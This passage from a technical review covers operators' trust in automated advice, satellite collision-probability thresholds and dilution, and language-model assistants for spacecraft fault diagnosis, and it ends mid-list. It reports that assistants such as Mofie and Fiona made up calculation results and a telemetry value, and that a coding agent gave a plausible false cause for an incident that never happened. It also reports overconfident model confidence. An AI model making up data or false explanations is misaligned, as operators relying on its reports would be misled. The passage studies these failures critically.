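Buchner's thesis includes a larger set of decisions of this kind. Twelve participants checked an automated system that reported whether satellite images showed troop movements. The screen showed the system's recommendation and confidence, an ordinary image, a thermal image and a panel indicating whether any data were missing. Two versions of the system were right 67.4% of the time and two were right 83.8%. Participants did not know these percentages, according to *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (2025), which describes the same task.

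The participants reviewed 6,527 recommendations, of which 1,517 were wrong. They accepted 90.6% of the correct ones, an underreliance rate of 9.4%. Buchner gives their overall accuracy as 78.8%. If that figure covers these recommendations, they followed about 60% of the wrong ones, correcting about 600 of the system's errors and introducing about 470 of their own. This estimate is rough because the thesis also gives 78.8% as the share of recommendations that were correct.

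Participants were better at catching errors when more of the evidence contradicted the system. When only one source contradicted it, they did best if that source was the ordinary image on the left of the screen, where they also spent the most time looking. They may have started there because they read from left to right, or because the image was easier to understand than the other panels. Either way, having the evidence somewhere on the screen was not enough. In the battery example, the age of the heater reading should appear next to the heater fault, where an operator will see it before deciding.

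Participants' trust ratings were a poor guide to their behavior, correlating at only 0.25 with the number of recommendations they accepted. A model based mainly on eye movements explained 28% of the variation in trust and 5% of the changes from one rating to the next. Questionnaires and eye trackers therefore cannot replace counting how often people follow wrong advice and reject correct advice.

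A control centre could count both by replaying old faults. Operators would first record their own diagnosis, then see the tool's advice and make a final decision. Without that first diagnosis, an operator who agreed with wrong advice might already have made the same mistake before seeing it.

The test also needs enough wrong advice. A tool that is right 95% of the time would make only about 20 errors in 400 cases, so the team may have to add errors deliberately. If the team adds too many, operators will learn to distrust the tool and behave differently than in normal work.

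### Whether more explanation helps

In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on 30 people. Each person used a high-, medium- or low-accuracy version of Daphne, in one session with explanations and one without. Explanations improved diagnostic performance and raised trust, situation awareness and confidence. Higher trust does not by itself mean that operators rely on a tool more sensibly.

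Daphne's accuracy affected performance, workload and confidence, but it had no significant effect on trust. With about ten people in each group, a comparison of two groups would reliably detect only a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so smaller differences in trust could easily have gone unnoticed. The result is therefore only weak evidence for the worrying possibility that people trusted a bad adviser as much as a good one.

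An explanation can improve people's performance without helping them judge when to rely on a tool. If the tool is usually right, an explanation that persuades people to accept everything it suggests will raise their average score, but it will also make them more likely to follow the tool when it is wrong.

Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, compared two ways of showing operators how likely a diagnosis was. Participants diagnosed simulated spacecraft faults in two sessions. In one, Daphne described the likelihood of each diagnosis in qualitative terms, and in the other it gave numerical likelihoods with detailed justifications. Both sessions included cases where Daphne's diagnosis was fairly certain and cases where it was not.

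Participants did significantly worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the fuller explanations were particularly helpful in those cases. This is the best direct evidence for giving operators more than a verbal label. However, the fuller explanations included both numbers and justifications, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. Testing a version with numbers alone would separate their effects, and operators could read that version much more quickly.

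Research outside spaceflight suggests caution in how AI advice is explained to operators. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 medical images with AI advice. The advice came with a written explanation, highlighting on the image, both, or neither. Written explanations led participants to rely too much on the AI, while written explanations combined with highlighting were the most useful. Participants performed worse when the AI gave a correct diagnosis with a largely incorrect explanation.

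Spacecraft tools can produce bad explanations too. *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection* (2026) tested two common methods, LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to a detector's result. On simulated thruster and reaction-wheel faults, the methods identified the right inputs when the fault was severe. They did worse when the fault was subtle or the detector performed poorly, so operators need to be most careful with explanations in those cases, even though that is when they most want them.

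People's preferences don't reliably show whether an explanation helps them make better decisions. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026) compared highlighted text, tables, flowcharts and decision trees for explaining an AI's medical diagnoses. The format changed how much participants trusted the AI and how much mental effort they reported, but had no significant effect on their diagnostic accuracy.

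Some evidence also supports giving explanations. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), a review of experiments, found that people tend to perform better when a system gives reasons for its proposals, usually without a higher workload, though the effects varied with the task and the information shown. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (2022) describes an earlier experiment with a simulated drone swarm. Trust that came mainly from the system's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust that came from seeing how it worked made them better at rejecting its mistakes.

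*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) found similarly mixed results in medicine. In 11 of the 57 studies it reviewed, clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, partly because of good explanations and confidence signals. But it also found overreliance and related biases, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

An explanation is more likely to help operators judge when to rely on a system if it includes something they can check. These results do not support the claim that more explanation always improves that judgment. For example, "The heater may be stuck on because the temperature pattern resembles previous heater faults" sounds reasonable but is hard to test. If the message is instead "The heater may be stuck on; its last current reading is six hours old", the operator can request a new current reading.

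A sensible console would show the warning and its probability first, with the age of any critical reading beside them. Operators could open the ranked causes and the evidence as needed. Before adopting the design, the team should test it with experienced operators against the existing display and emergency chart. The test should include some cases where the tool gives a convincing explanation for the wrong diagnosis.

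## Deciding on a manoeuvre from a collision probability

Operators have acted on computed probabilities for much longer in collision avoidance than in fault detection. By 1992, researchers supporting the Space Shuttle had worked out how to calculate the chance that two objects in orbit would hit each other. Many satellite teams now decide whether to move a satellite by comparing this probability with a threshold. The calculation doesn't need AI. Experts have disagreed for about two decades over what a low probability means when the tracking data are poor.

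### From tracking data to a probability

The US military tracks satellites and larger debris with radars and telescopes and predicts their paths. When two objects are due to pass close together, which is called a conjunction, the Space Force's 19th Space Defense Squadron issues a conjunction data message for the satellite's operator. The message gives the time of closest approach, the predicted positions and velocities, and a covariance for each object, which describes how large the position errors are likely to be in each direction. In 2023 the squadron produced about 600,000 messages a day, three times the 2020 rate, according to the German Aerospace Center's *Collision avoidance*.

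Errors grow the further ahead the prediction runs. Vincent explains in *Bridging the gap between academia and operations for orbital debris risk mitigation* that a major cause is atmospheric drag, which depends on solar activity that nobody can forecast exactly. An operator typically gets about three messages a day for a week, and the errors usually shrink as the encounter approaches.

Most objects in low orbit pass each other so fast that their paths are almost straight during the encounter. Software can therefore work in the flat plane at right angles to their relative motion. It combines the two covariances and calculates the probability that the true miss distance is smaller than *R*, the combined radius of the two objects. If the position error has the same standard deviation σ in both directions of the plane, and *R* is much smaller than σ, this is roughly the probability density at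 the predicted miss distance *d* multiplied by the area of a circle of radius *R*:

*P* = π*R*² × (1/2πσ²) exp(−*d*²/2σ²) = (*R*²/2σ²) exp(−*d*²/2σ²)

*Aerodynamic Collision Avoidance Manoeuvres in Very Low Earth Orbit* (2026) uses an approximation of this kind, which treats the density as constant across the circle. With *R* = 20 m, *d* = 1,000 m and σ = 707 m, *P* is about 1.5 in 10,000.

Doubling *R* would quadruple the probability. Operators often choose a cautious value for *R* by drawing a sphere around the whole spacecraft, including its solar panels, although much of the sphere is empty.

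### Thresholds and deadlines

NASA's collision avoidance handbook (2026) recommends acting when the probability of collision exceeds 1 in 10,000, or a stricter limit such as 1 in 100,000 for more cautious missions. Vincent gives a rough justification for the 1 in 10,000 figure, which is that NASA limits the risk from debris over a whole mission to 1 in 1,000, and this would allow a satellite about ten encounters just below the threshold without acting.

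*Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge* (Uriot, Abay and colleagues, 2020) reports that ESA's missions in low orbit use collision probability thresholds between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. ESA starts monitoring an encounter when the probability reaches about a tenth of the mission's threshold. If the probability comes close to the threshold, the Space Debris Office alerts the control team and meets with flight dynamics and mission operations to consider a manoeuvre. *ESA's collision avoidance system at ESOC* (Merz, Funke and colleagues, 2025) describes how ESA is now modernising this system to take warnings from several data providers and combine automated and manual steps.

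Few collision alerts lead to a manoeuvre. Asianet Newsable, citing India's annual assessment, reported that Indian spacecraft received more than 150,000 alerts in 2025 and made 18 avoidance manoeuvres.

Vincent describes a typical timetable for a group of Earth-observation satellites. From about five and a half days to two and a half days before closest approach, the team monitors the encounter and starts planning a manoeuvre if necessary. It completes the manoeuvre's design, approval and upload between 60 and 12 hours before closest approach. NASA calls the latest time for a decision the "maneuver commitment point".

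Manoeuvring early saves fuel because a small change in speed alters the time a satellite takes to complete each orbit, so its displacement along the orbit keeps growing. A change of 5 mm per second shifts it by about 0.3 km in six hours and 1.3 km in a day. Waiting gives the team more tracking data, which usually show that no manoeuvre is necessary. NASA offers no general rule for choosing between acting early and waiting, and notes that staffing often determines the choice.

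NASA also recommends that a manoeuvre bring the probability down to 3.2 in a million or less. In the example, the satellite would have to increase the miss distance from 1,000 m to about 2,200 m. The team should submit the new path for screening before moving, to make sure it does not create another encounter above the threshold. The team should also check that the data are good enough to act on. If the prediction covers a longer period than the observations used to determine the orbit, for example, a manoeuvre could make matters worse.

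### When poorer data turn "move" into "do nothing"

In the example, changing only the position error changes the decision:

| Position error σ | Collision probability | Decision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 2 in 100 million | Do nothing |
| 300 m | 9 in a million | Do nothing |
| 707 m | 1.5 in 10,000 | Move |
| 5,000 m | 8 in a million | Do nothing |

The probability is highest when σ is *d*/√2, or 707 m here. Below that, the tracking is good enough to show that the objects will probably miss. Above it, the probability spreads over such a large area that little of it falls within 20 m of the satellite. Engineers call this effect dilution. The probabilities for σ of 300 m and 5,000 m are almost the same, but only the first is good evidence that the satellite is safe.

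In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019) compare this with two cars in a large car park. If we know they are at opposite ends, we can be confident they are not side by side. If we know only that both are somewhere in the car park, they are still unlikely to be side by side, but we know almost nothing about where they are.

With large enough errors, the calculation cannot produce a warning. When σ exceeds 1,414 m in the example, the probability stays below 1 in 10,000 even if the best estimate is a direct hit. Better tracking of the operator's own satellite may hardly help. If the satellite's error is 50 m and the debris's error is 5,000 m, the combined error is still about 5,000 m.

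Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, calculated how often a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, then in use at NASA, would flag two objects that were actually on course for a direct hit. It would flag 91.2% of such cases when σ was 10 times *R*, 64.8% at 20 times *R*, and none above about 34 times *R*. Under the simple formula, a threshold *T* flags a share of 1 − 2*T*(σ/*R*)², or none if this is negative. The next table applies this formula to *R* = 20 m. Its last column uses the threshold that SpaceX (2026) reports for its Starlink satellites.

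| Position error σ | Flagged at 1 in 10,000 | Flagged at 1 in 100,000 | Flagged at 3 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 98% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 m | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 5,000 m | 0% | 0% | 96% |

### The dispute over dilution

Balch and colleagues argue that the collision probability is misleading because the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from imperfect measurement of the objects' paths. Poorer measurements can lower the calculated probability, but they do not make two objects on a collision course any safer. A wider spread of possible paths would make a collision less likely if the motion were random, for example if a faulty thruster were pushing a satellite in random directions.

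The false confidence theorem generalises the point. Whatever the true value of a quantity, a small enough region around it will almost always get a low probability, so the false statement that the value lies outside that region will almost always get a high one. For two objects in orbit that are going to collide, the small region is "collision" and the false statement is "no collision".

Hejduk and colleagues, writing for NASA's conjunction assessment programme, accept that a diluted probability does not prove a satellite safe, but they still recommend treating it like any other probability, with "do nothing" as the default. Manoeuvres interrupt science and can go wrong, for example if a thruster sticks. Satellites also face hundreds of thousands of debris fragments too small to track. The team estimates that operators cannot detect about 95% of potential collisions, so it sees an ambiguous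 encounter as a small addition to a risk operators already accept.

The comparison with untracked debris is weak, because a team can request more observations of a tracked object or move the spacecraft out of its way. The objection about workload is harder to answer. Hejduk and colleagues applied two proposed remedies to about 11,000 past encounters of 12 NASA spacecraft. Among encounters affected by dilution, the ordinary threshold would have required 48 manoeuvres two days before closest approach.

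One remedy, the maximum probability method, reduces σ in the calculation until the probability peaks, then compares the peak with the threshold. This method required 95 manoeuvres. Balch and colleagues favour the other remedy, which is to move the spacecraft whenever the regions that probably contain the objects overlap. A version using 95% regions required 364 manoeuvres. In the example with σ = 5,000 m, that version would require a manoeuvre for any predicted miss distance below about 12 km.

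Both sides can be right about the numbers. If the stated errors are accurate and the tracking data are all that anyone knows about the paths, about one in 125,000 encounters with a probability of 8 in a million will end in a collision. An operator who ignores all these encounters will rarely be wrong, but will miss every collision among them. The dispute is therefore largely about whether to limit unnecessary manoeuvres or missed collisions, which depends on the consequences of each.

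### Better data and other remedies

More tracking is the best remedy where available, because it can show whether a diluted encounter is dangerous. The probability may rise at first. If new data reduced σ in the example from 5,000 m to 707 m without changing the predicted miss distance, the decision would change from "do nothing" to "move". *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026) also says that better data can raise or lower the probability of a particular collision while reducing the number of ambiguous cases overall.

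When no more tracking is available, the maximum probability is a useful second number to display. Satcat's *Pc Dilution*, the documentation for a commercial warning service, describes showing it beside the ordinary probability for high-uncertainty encounters. In the simple formula the maximum is about 0.37*R*²/*d*², so with *R* = 20 m it exceeds 1 in 10,000 whenever the predicted miss distance *d* is below about 1.2 km. The probability can still rise above this maximum later, because new tracking usually changes the predicted miss distance as well as the error.

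NASA also recommends manoeuvring if the predicted miss distance is smaller than the two objects' combined radius, whatever the collision probability. This rule helps little when the data are very poor. With σ = 5,000 m, two objects on course for a direct hit would have only about an 8 in a million chance of a predicted miss below 20 m. A larger distance threshold would catch more real collisions but also require more manoeuvres.

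All these calculations assume that the stated error is correct. If the true σ in the example is 707 m but the message gives 200 m, the computed probability will be about 8,000 times too low. The maximum probability method will not correct this, because it only reduces the stated error further. SpaceX reports receiving covariances from other operators that understated the error in this way, along with some predicted paths that the satellites could not physically have followed.

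In 2026, Oltrogge, chief scientist at the commercial tracking data and analysis company COMSPOC, wrote in *The confidence deficit in space* that typical operators may be removing only 7% of their collision risk. He argued that better data and suitable thresholds would reduce warnings and prevent more collisions. According to ISS Tracker's *Improved thresholds and SSA accuracy can reduce most satellite collision risk*, the 7% comes from a model of objects in orbit that uses size estimates from several databases. It is not a count of collisions, and COMSPOC has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The general claim is still credible, since a threshold of 1 in 10,000 misses half of direct hits in the example once σ reaches 1 km.

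### What machine learning has added

Since most alarming encounters turn out to be harmless, a good forecast of the final probability could save operators work. In 2019, ESA released almost 200,000 messages about 15,321 encounters and held a competition to test whether machine learning could provide one. Participants had to predict the probability in the last message using only the messages from at least two days before closest approach, when operators have to plan a manoeuvre.

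Only 30 encounters in the database had a final probability of 1 in 10,000 or more, so ESA counted anything above 1 in a million as high risk. That gave 515 cases. The score was

mean squared error for high-risk cases / F₂

where lower is better. The error is measured in powers of ten, and F₂ combines precision with the share of high-risk cases found, giving more weight to the latter.

| Method | Score | Mean squared error | F₂ |
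|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest known probability | 0.694 | 0.513 | 0.739 |
| First-placed team | 0.556 | 0.407 | 0.733 |
| Second-placed team | 0.571 | 0.437 | 0.765 |
| Third-placed team | 0.585 | 0.441 | 0.753 |

Of the 96 teams, only 12 beat the simple method of repeating the latest probability. The winners reduced the typical error from a factor of about 5.2 to about 4.3, but were slightly worse than the simple method at separating high-risk from low-risk cases. Their first attempts, using standard machine learning, scored between 0.83 and 1.0, worse than the simple method. They won with a short list of hand-set rules, such as raising any probability between about 5 and 40 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000. The third-placed team used a neural network.

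Even the winning score overstates how useful the rules would be in operations. High-risk cases made up about 7% of the test data but only 3% of the whole database, and the winners used trial and error to identify some of them. On the training data, where such cases were rarer, their rules scored 1.08, against 0.80 for the simple method. The competition also tested how well teams predicted a later calculation of the collision probability, not whether the objects collided, so a model that predicted the final probability perfectly would reproduce any dilution in it.

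Researchers have since tried to overcome the shortage of data. *Spacecraft Collision Risk Assessment with Probabilistic Programming* (2020) describes a model that can generate realistic artificial encounters for training. *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026) reviews this model and other tools, including Kessler, an open-source program that forecasts how an encounter will develop, and NASA's experiments with software that recommends whether to move. These tools help operators decide which encounters to examine first, but people still decide whether to manoeuvre. None of the tools can supply position data that tracking did not collect.

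### Automated avoidance in constellations

SpaceX automates collision avoidance for Starlink, whose satellites make too many manoeuvres for any control team to review each one. The company reported to the US communications regulator that its first-generation satellites made 65,137 manoeuvres and its second-generation satellites made 142,015 from December 2025 to May 2026, or about one every 76 seconds overall.

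SpaceX chose the threshold of 3 in 10 million itself and also applies criteria based on miss distance. Based on probability alone, a threshold this low makes economic sense only if a collision would cost over three million times as much as a manoeuvre. It also makes the number of manoeuvres a poor measure of danger. Starlink satellites made 144,404 manoeuvres in the same months a year earlier, but SpaceX had lowered its threshold during that period, as de Selding pointed out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*. Space Intel Report gave a six-month total of only 2,219 for an earlier period, when the threshold was 1 in 100,000 and the constellation was much smaller.

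An automated satellite can endanger its neighbours if nobody else knows where it is going. NASA therefore recommends that it send each planned manoeuvre to its ground control early enough for the US military to screen the new path. The operator should also publish the path, and the satellite should follow it unless safety requires a change. Because screening happens only every eight hours, a plan that just misses one round may take up to 16 hours to clear. NASA also wants ground teams to be able to stop any automated manoeuvre, and to suspend automatic avoidance while another operator moves its satellite.

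The last recommendation is for encounters between two satellites that can both manoeuvre. If each operator independently raises its satellite's orbit, they may cause the collision they were trying to prevent. NASA advises the operators to contact each other, agree which satellite will move, and keep the other on its published path until the encounter is over.

SpaceX says it coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in the six months, but usually moved its own satellites. When another satellite is passing through Starlink's orbits, the two operators typically divide the responsibility by time. The other operator can move well in advance, and SpaceX takes over closer to the encounter if the risk is still too high, so neither has to consult the other about every manoeuvre. SpaceX counted fewer than 20 cases outside such agreements in which another satellite moved to avoid one of SpaceX's.

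These arrangements depend on operators sharing their plans and answering messages. SpaceX reports that many do not, and that Chinese and Russian operators in particular often share neither planned paths nor contact details. If SpaceX cannot reach the other operator in a high-risk encounter, it moves its own satellite, which is safe only if the other satellite does not also manoeuvre unannounced. NASA is working with industry on a prototype clearing house that would screen new plans almost immediately and let two spacecraft assign responsibility for moving.

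## Diagnosing faults with language-model assistants

Operators have no formula for finding the cause of a fault, whereas they can calculate a collision probability from tracking data. Much of the evidence about a fault is in text such as manuals, old anomaly reports, shift logs and emails. A language-model assistant can search these documents and draft an explanation far faster than an engineer can read them, but the engineer then has to judge whether the explanation is right.

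### From a question to an answer

A language model has little information about any particular spacecraft, so most control-centre assistants use retrieval-augmented generation. A program finds relevant passages in the mission's documents and gives them to the model with the question. *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (Belo, Guimarães and Soares, 2026) tested a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on 60 questions about ESA mission designs. The model answered three correctly without any documents and 56 correctly when given the correct passage.

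ESA and the German control centre built their incident assistant, AIIA, on the same small model. AIIA covers faults at ground stations, and engineers put their questions to a chat assistant called Engi. Policella and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Software cuts incident logs, anomaly reports, station journals, emails and chats into short passages. It turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
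2. When an engineer asks a question, Engi chooses which collection to search and can narrow the search by station, spacecraft or date.
3. It retrieves the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's.
4. A grading step removes passages that are not relevant.
5. The language model drafts an answer from the remaining passages.
6. A second model checks whether those passages support the draft.
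7. The engineer sees the answer and can look at the sources.

AIIA also suggests a category for the cause. One method picks the most common category among similar past incidents, so if six of the ten closest were receiver faults, it suggests a receiver fault. The other uses a language model to choose a category based on the new incident and the old ones.

By May 2025, 14 ESA missions were using OCAI, a search tool that found documents but did not yet generate answers from them. The developers were still adding that feature, so OCAI could not give a wrong diagnosis, though it could return the wrong document. According to Madhogaria and colleagues, it can match keywords, which works well for a document number, or compare vectors, which works better for an abstract question. It can also do a keyword search first and then re-rank the results by similarity of meaning. A knowledge graph records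 how commands, telemetry parameters and procedures are related, so a search for one can bring up the others.

Re-ranking helps only moderately. Belo and colleagues had a larger language model grade the top three passages for each question. In the best setup they tested, which used short passages, re-ranking raised the share of highly relevant passages from 43% to 48%.

### What the developers tested

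EUMETSAT has experimented with four assistants for the engineers who maintain its mission control software. *Maintenance lifecycle of mission control applications* (Vicente, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as exploratory and the assistants as not ready for production. A fifth experiment, described in *Conceptual Use and Architecture of LLM-Agents in Satellite Operations* (Campanelli and Hiebl, 2025), used a simulated satellite.

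| Assistant | What its developers tried | What they did not report |
|---|---|---|
| Engi | A standard set of questions about ground-station incidents, with user testing still under way in May 2025 | Accuracy of its answers or suggested causes |
| OCAI | Everyday document searches on ESA missions | How often it finds the right document |
| Mofie | Questions about mission control software, with four published examples | Accuracy on a larger set of questions |
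| Fiona | Operating a simulator and reading telemetry through chat, with three examples | How often it returns a wrong value |
| Alex | Following one simplified procedure | Performance with real interfaces |
| Sara | Reproducing software faults from users' reports, with three examples | Success rate |
| Campanelli and Hiebl's assistant | One simulated solar-array fault | Diagnostic accuracy |

Mofie answered two of its four published questions well. For another, it gave a procedure for the wrong system, although the user still found the answer helpful. The last question required a calculation from data Mofie could not access, and it made up the results.

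Fiona's mistake is more worrying for an operator. When asked for the value of a telemetry parameter, Fiona made one up. Vicente and colleagues attribute the error to the long conversation history and the model's limited ability. In another example, Fiona retrieved the parameter successfully. A made-up voltage looks just like a real one on a screen, so the operator would have to check it against the telemetry archive.

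Alex's developers fixed the order of its steps in advance and connected it to dummy versions of the control software. The demonstration therefore could not show how Alex would respond when real interfaces time out or return errors, though the developers say the dummy interfaces did not affect the outcome. Sara chose reasonable steps for two software faults and correctly identified a third request as outside its abilities.

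In Campanelli and Hiebl's scenario, an operator halved the output of one solar panel. The battery fell to 23.5 volts, below its 24-volt limit, and the array voltage was low even though the satellite was in sunlight. The assistant found the relevant procedure, suggested a degraded panel and proposed switching off a non-essential load. But its published reasoning mentions the "recently simulated panel degradation", which an operator would not know about in a real fault. The example shows that the software can get from an alert to an approved command, but is poor evidence that the assistant can diagnose a fault.

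### Tests with newer models

Stronger models diagnose faults better, though the available tests come from outside spaceflight. *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026) tested models on a simulated underwater vehicle whose centre of gravity had shifted. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 listed the shift among its top three causes in 85% to 90% of trials, and ranked it first in 75%, 70% and 43% of trials in the test's three tiers. The smaller models ranked it first in at most 30% of trials.

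This gap matters because a control centre may have to use a model that fits on its own computers. Belo and colleagues point out that much mission data is too sensitive for cloud services. GPT-5.5 was also unreliable at choosing what to do. When the vehicle should have aborted its mission, the model chose correctly in every cruise trial but in only 33% of descent trials.

Researchers have examined the diagnostic process more closely in cloud computing. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analysed 5,000 investigations by language-model agents. The agents often found the faulty service without working out how the fault had spread, and in failed investigations they often left decisive evidence unused. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), some agents reached the right diagnosis without checking the fact that would have proved it.

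Agents can also create misleading evidence. In one *Cloud-OpsBench* example, an agent tests a connection on the wrong port and treats the resulting failure as a symptom. A spacecraft assistant could make the same mistake by requesting data from an instrument that is switched off and interpreting the lack of a reply as a fault.

A better model may not be enough to fix these problems. *Beyond Fault Localization* found that the pattern of mistakes depended more on the software around the model than on the model itself. A prototype designed to prevent the common mistakes improved accuracy in all 14 configurations tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. But cloud engineers can query their systems almost whenever they like, while a spacecraft team may have to wait hours for the next contact.

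### Three reasons to doubt an answer

An assistant's sources may be wrong. A manual may describe equipment that has since changed, or an old incident may be in the wrong category. Policella and colleagues note that engineers sometimes recategorise an incident without officially recording why, so a vote among past incidents can repeat an old mistake. Engi also takes in emails and chats during an investigation, so an engineer's guess could later appear as evidence in the same investigation.

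*FaulT-Bench* (2026) tests this weakness in agents that repair computer networks. Some of its trouble tickets name the wrong device or cause, or report a problem that does not exist, to test whether the agent corrects the error or accepts it. A control centre could build a similar test from old incident reports by changing one important detail in each.

The source may also be right but not support the answer. Engi uses a second model to catch unsupported answers, but Policella and colleagues do not report how many it misses. The engineer can check an answer by opening the cited passage.

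Assistants can also be too cautious. Llama 3 8B got four questions wrong despite having the correct passage, and in three of them it failed to connect the passage with the mission in the question. One passage gave the total area of a solar array as 30 square metres but did not name ATHENA, the mission in the question, so the model replied that the information was missing. Adding the mission's name to every passage would help with this and make it easier to notice when an assistant has used a passage about a different spacecraft.

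Finally, a diagnosis may be wrong even when accurate sources support every statement in it. *Causely* (2026), a report by a company that sells diagnostic software, gives an example in which someone asked a coding agent for the cause of an incident that had not happened. The agent found real connection errors in a log, linked them to a real restart 74 minutes earlier and produced a plausible but false explanation.

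The same could happen with the solar-array fault. A manual might correctly state that a damaged panel lowers the array voltage, and telemetry might correctly show a low voltage in sunlight. But the voltage could also fall because the satellite had turned its panels away from the Sun. Measuring the satellite's orientation might show which explanation is right, but rereading the manual would not.

Suppose there is a 95% chance that an assistant's sources are right, a 95% chance that its answer follows from them and, if both are true, a 70% chance that its diagnosis is correct. The chance that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 63%. Even if an engineer confirms the first two, the diagnosis still has only a 70% chance of being correct.

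### What a model's stated confidence is worth

A language model can describe a false cause as fluently as a real one, so fluent wording does not help resolve this remaining doubt. An operator could ask the model how confident it is, but its stated confidence is often too high, especially for difficult problems.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy questions and most overconfident on hard ones. In the hardest part of one test, predicting a person's age at death to within a year, average confidence was 34%, but the true chance of being right was about 10%. If the same pattern holds for spacecraft, models will be most overconfident about unfamiliar faults.

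Some newer models do much better on questions with known answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, for which lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer (0.105). Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The human comparison is weak because it involved one person with a minute per question. The correct answer was also always among the four options, which an engineer facing a new fault cannot assume.

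Open research problems are more like a new fault in this respect, and even a very capable model was badly overconfident about them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved nine (10%). The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems. The model resolved four of the 17 it had given at least a 75% chance (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%).

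The overconfidence came partly from the study's design, because the model chose only problems it expected to have at least an even chance of solving. It also made its estimates before starting work, whereas an operator wants to know how much to trust a finished diagnosis. The ranking result suggests that operators could use stated confidence in a limited way, to decide which diagnosis to check first when an assistant has produced several.

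In a small test on simulated mission decisions, the confidence that language models stated was almost useless for telling their right answers from their wrong ones. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) tested three open models on ten anomalies, most of them in space missions, with a fixed list of responses to each. The models chose correctly in 80%, 60% and 50% of cases. Their average confidence was 0.84 when they were right and 0.82 when they were wrong.

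In one case, two of the models recommended correcting a small satellite's clock immediately, with a confidence of 0.92. The right answer was to tolerate the drift, because the correction would have taken more time than it was worth. Asking the models again would probably not have exposed the mistake, since repeated answers at the same setting agreed about 99% of the time. The paper recommends a majority vote, but a vote among these three models would have given the wrong answer. Ten cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

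A control centre could correct an assistant's stated confidence by comparing it with the outcomes of past cases, as it would with a novelty score. This would fix confidence that is too high on average, but even well-calibrated confidence may not separate right answers from wrong ones (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026).

### The false ammonia alarm

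On 14 January 2015, an alarm on the International Space Station indicated that toxic ammonia might be leaking into the cabin through a heat exchanger. Software stopped the ventilation, and the crew isolated themselves in the Russian segment. Controllers did not see the other signs of a leak they expected, and they traced the alarm to a faulty data-handling unit. Restarting the unit cleared the alarm, and air measurements found no ammonia.

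Lopez-Francos and colleagues use this event to show how an assistant could help a Mars-bound crew that is too far from Earth to wait for advice. In their design, the language model talks to the crew and coordinates the investigation. A separate diagnostic program, not the language model, ranks the possible causes by likelihood, and another program keeps the official record of the evidence.

After the alarm, preapproved software isolates the ventilation, and the assistant prompts the crew to move to a safe area. The diagnostic program evaluates three explanations: a real leak, a false reading from a sensor or data unit, and some other problem in the cooling system. The assistant then prompts the crew to report any irritation, haze, droplets or unusual noise they noticed before leaving. If nobody noticed any of these, a leak is less likely, but the crew stay isolated because a mistake could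 kill them.

The program then looks for evidence that would distinguish the explanations. Sending a person to the heat exchanger would be dangerous, so a robot goes to measure the air there. The record includes the source, time, location and quality of each piece of evidence. A missing reading, a failed measurement and a reading of no ammonia are recorded as different results.

The difference between a reading of zero and a missing reading can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose the chance of a leak is 20% before the robot arrives, and its sensor misses 10% of leaks and always reads zero when there is no leak. A reading of zero then lowers the chance of a leak to about 2.4%. If the robot never reaches the heat exchanger, the chance is still 20%. Software that recorded the missing measurement as zero would show the crew a risk about eight times too low.

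In the scenario, the robot detects no ammonia and separate diagnostics show an inconsistency in the data unit, so a false reading becomes the leading explanation. The next step is to restart the unit, which needs the crew's approval because it changes the state of the spacecraft. The design separates such commands from information-gathering, which the assistant can arrange from a fixed list of permitted actions. Once the crew agree, conventional software restarts the unit.

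The design requires an independent measurement of the cabin air and the crew's confirmation before normal operations resume, because clearing the alarm does not prove that the cabin is safe. The robot measured the air in only one place, and a restart could clear a false indication without giving any information about the air elsewhere.

Lopez-Francos and colleagues built a prototype with a desktop robot for the conversation and a mobile robot for the inspection. The mobile robot drove to a mock heat exchanger and took a real photograph, but the spacecraft telemetry and the ammonia reading were simulated. The parts worked together through the full sequence in the demonstrated run. They did not measure whether the system helps people diagnose faults more accurately or quickly. They also have not yet tested it with missing, delayed or conflicting evidence, when careful record-keeping would matter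 most.

### Checks before acting on an answer

*SREGym* (2026), a test for agents that repair cloud software, grades a diagnosis on whether it identifies the origin of the fault, the mechanism and the affected parts. An operator can ask similar questions, along with others suggested by the failures above:

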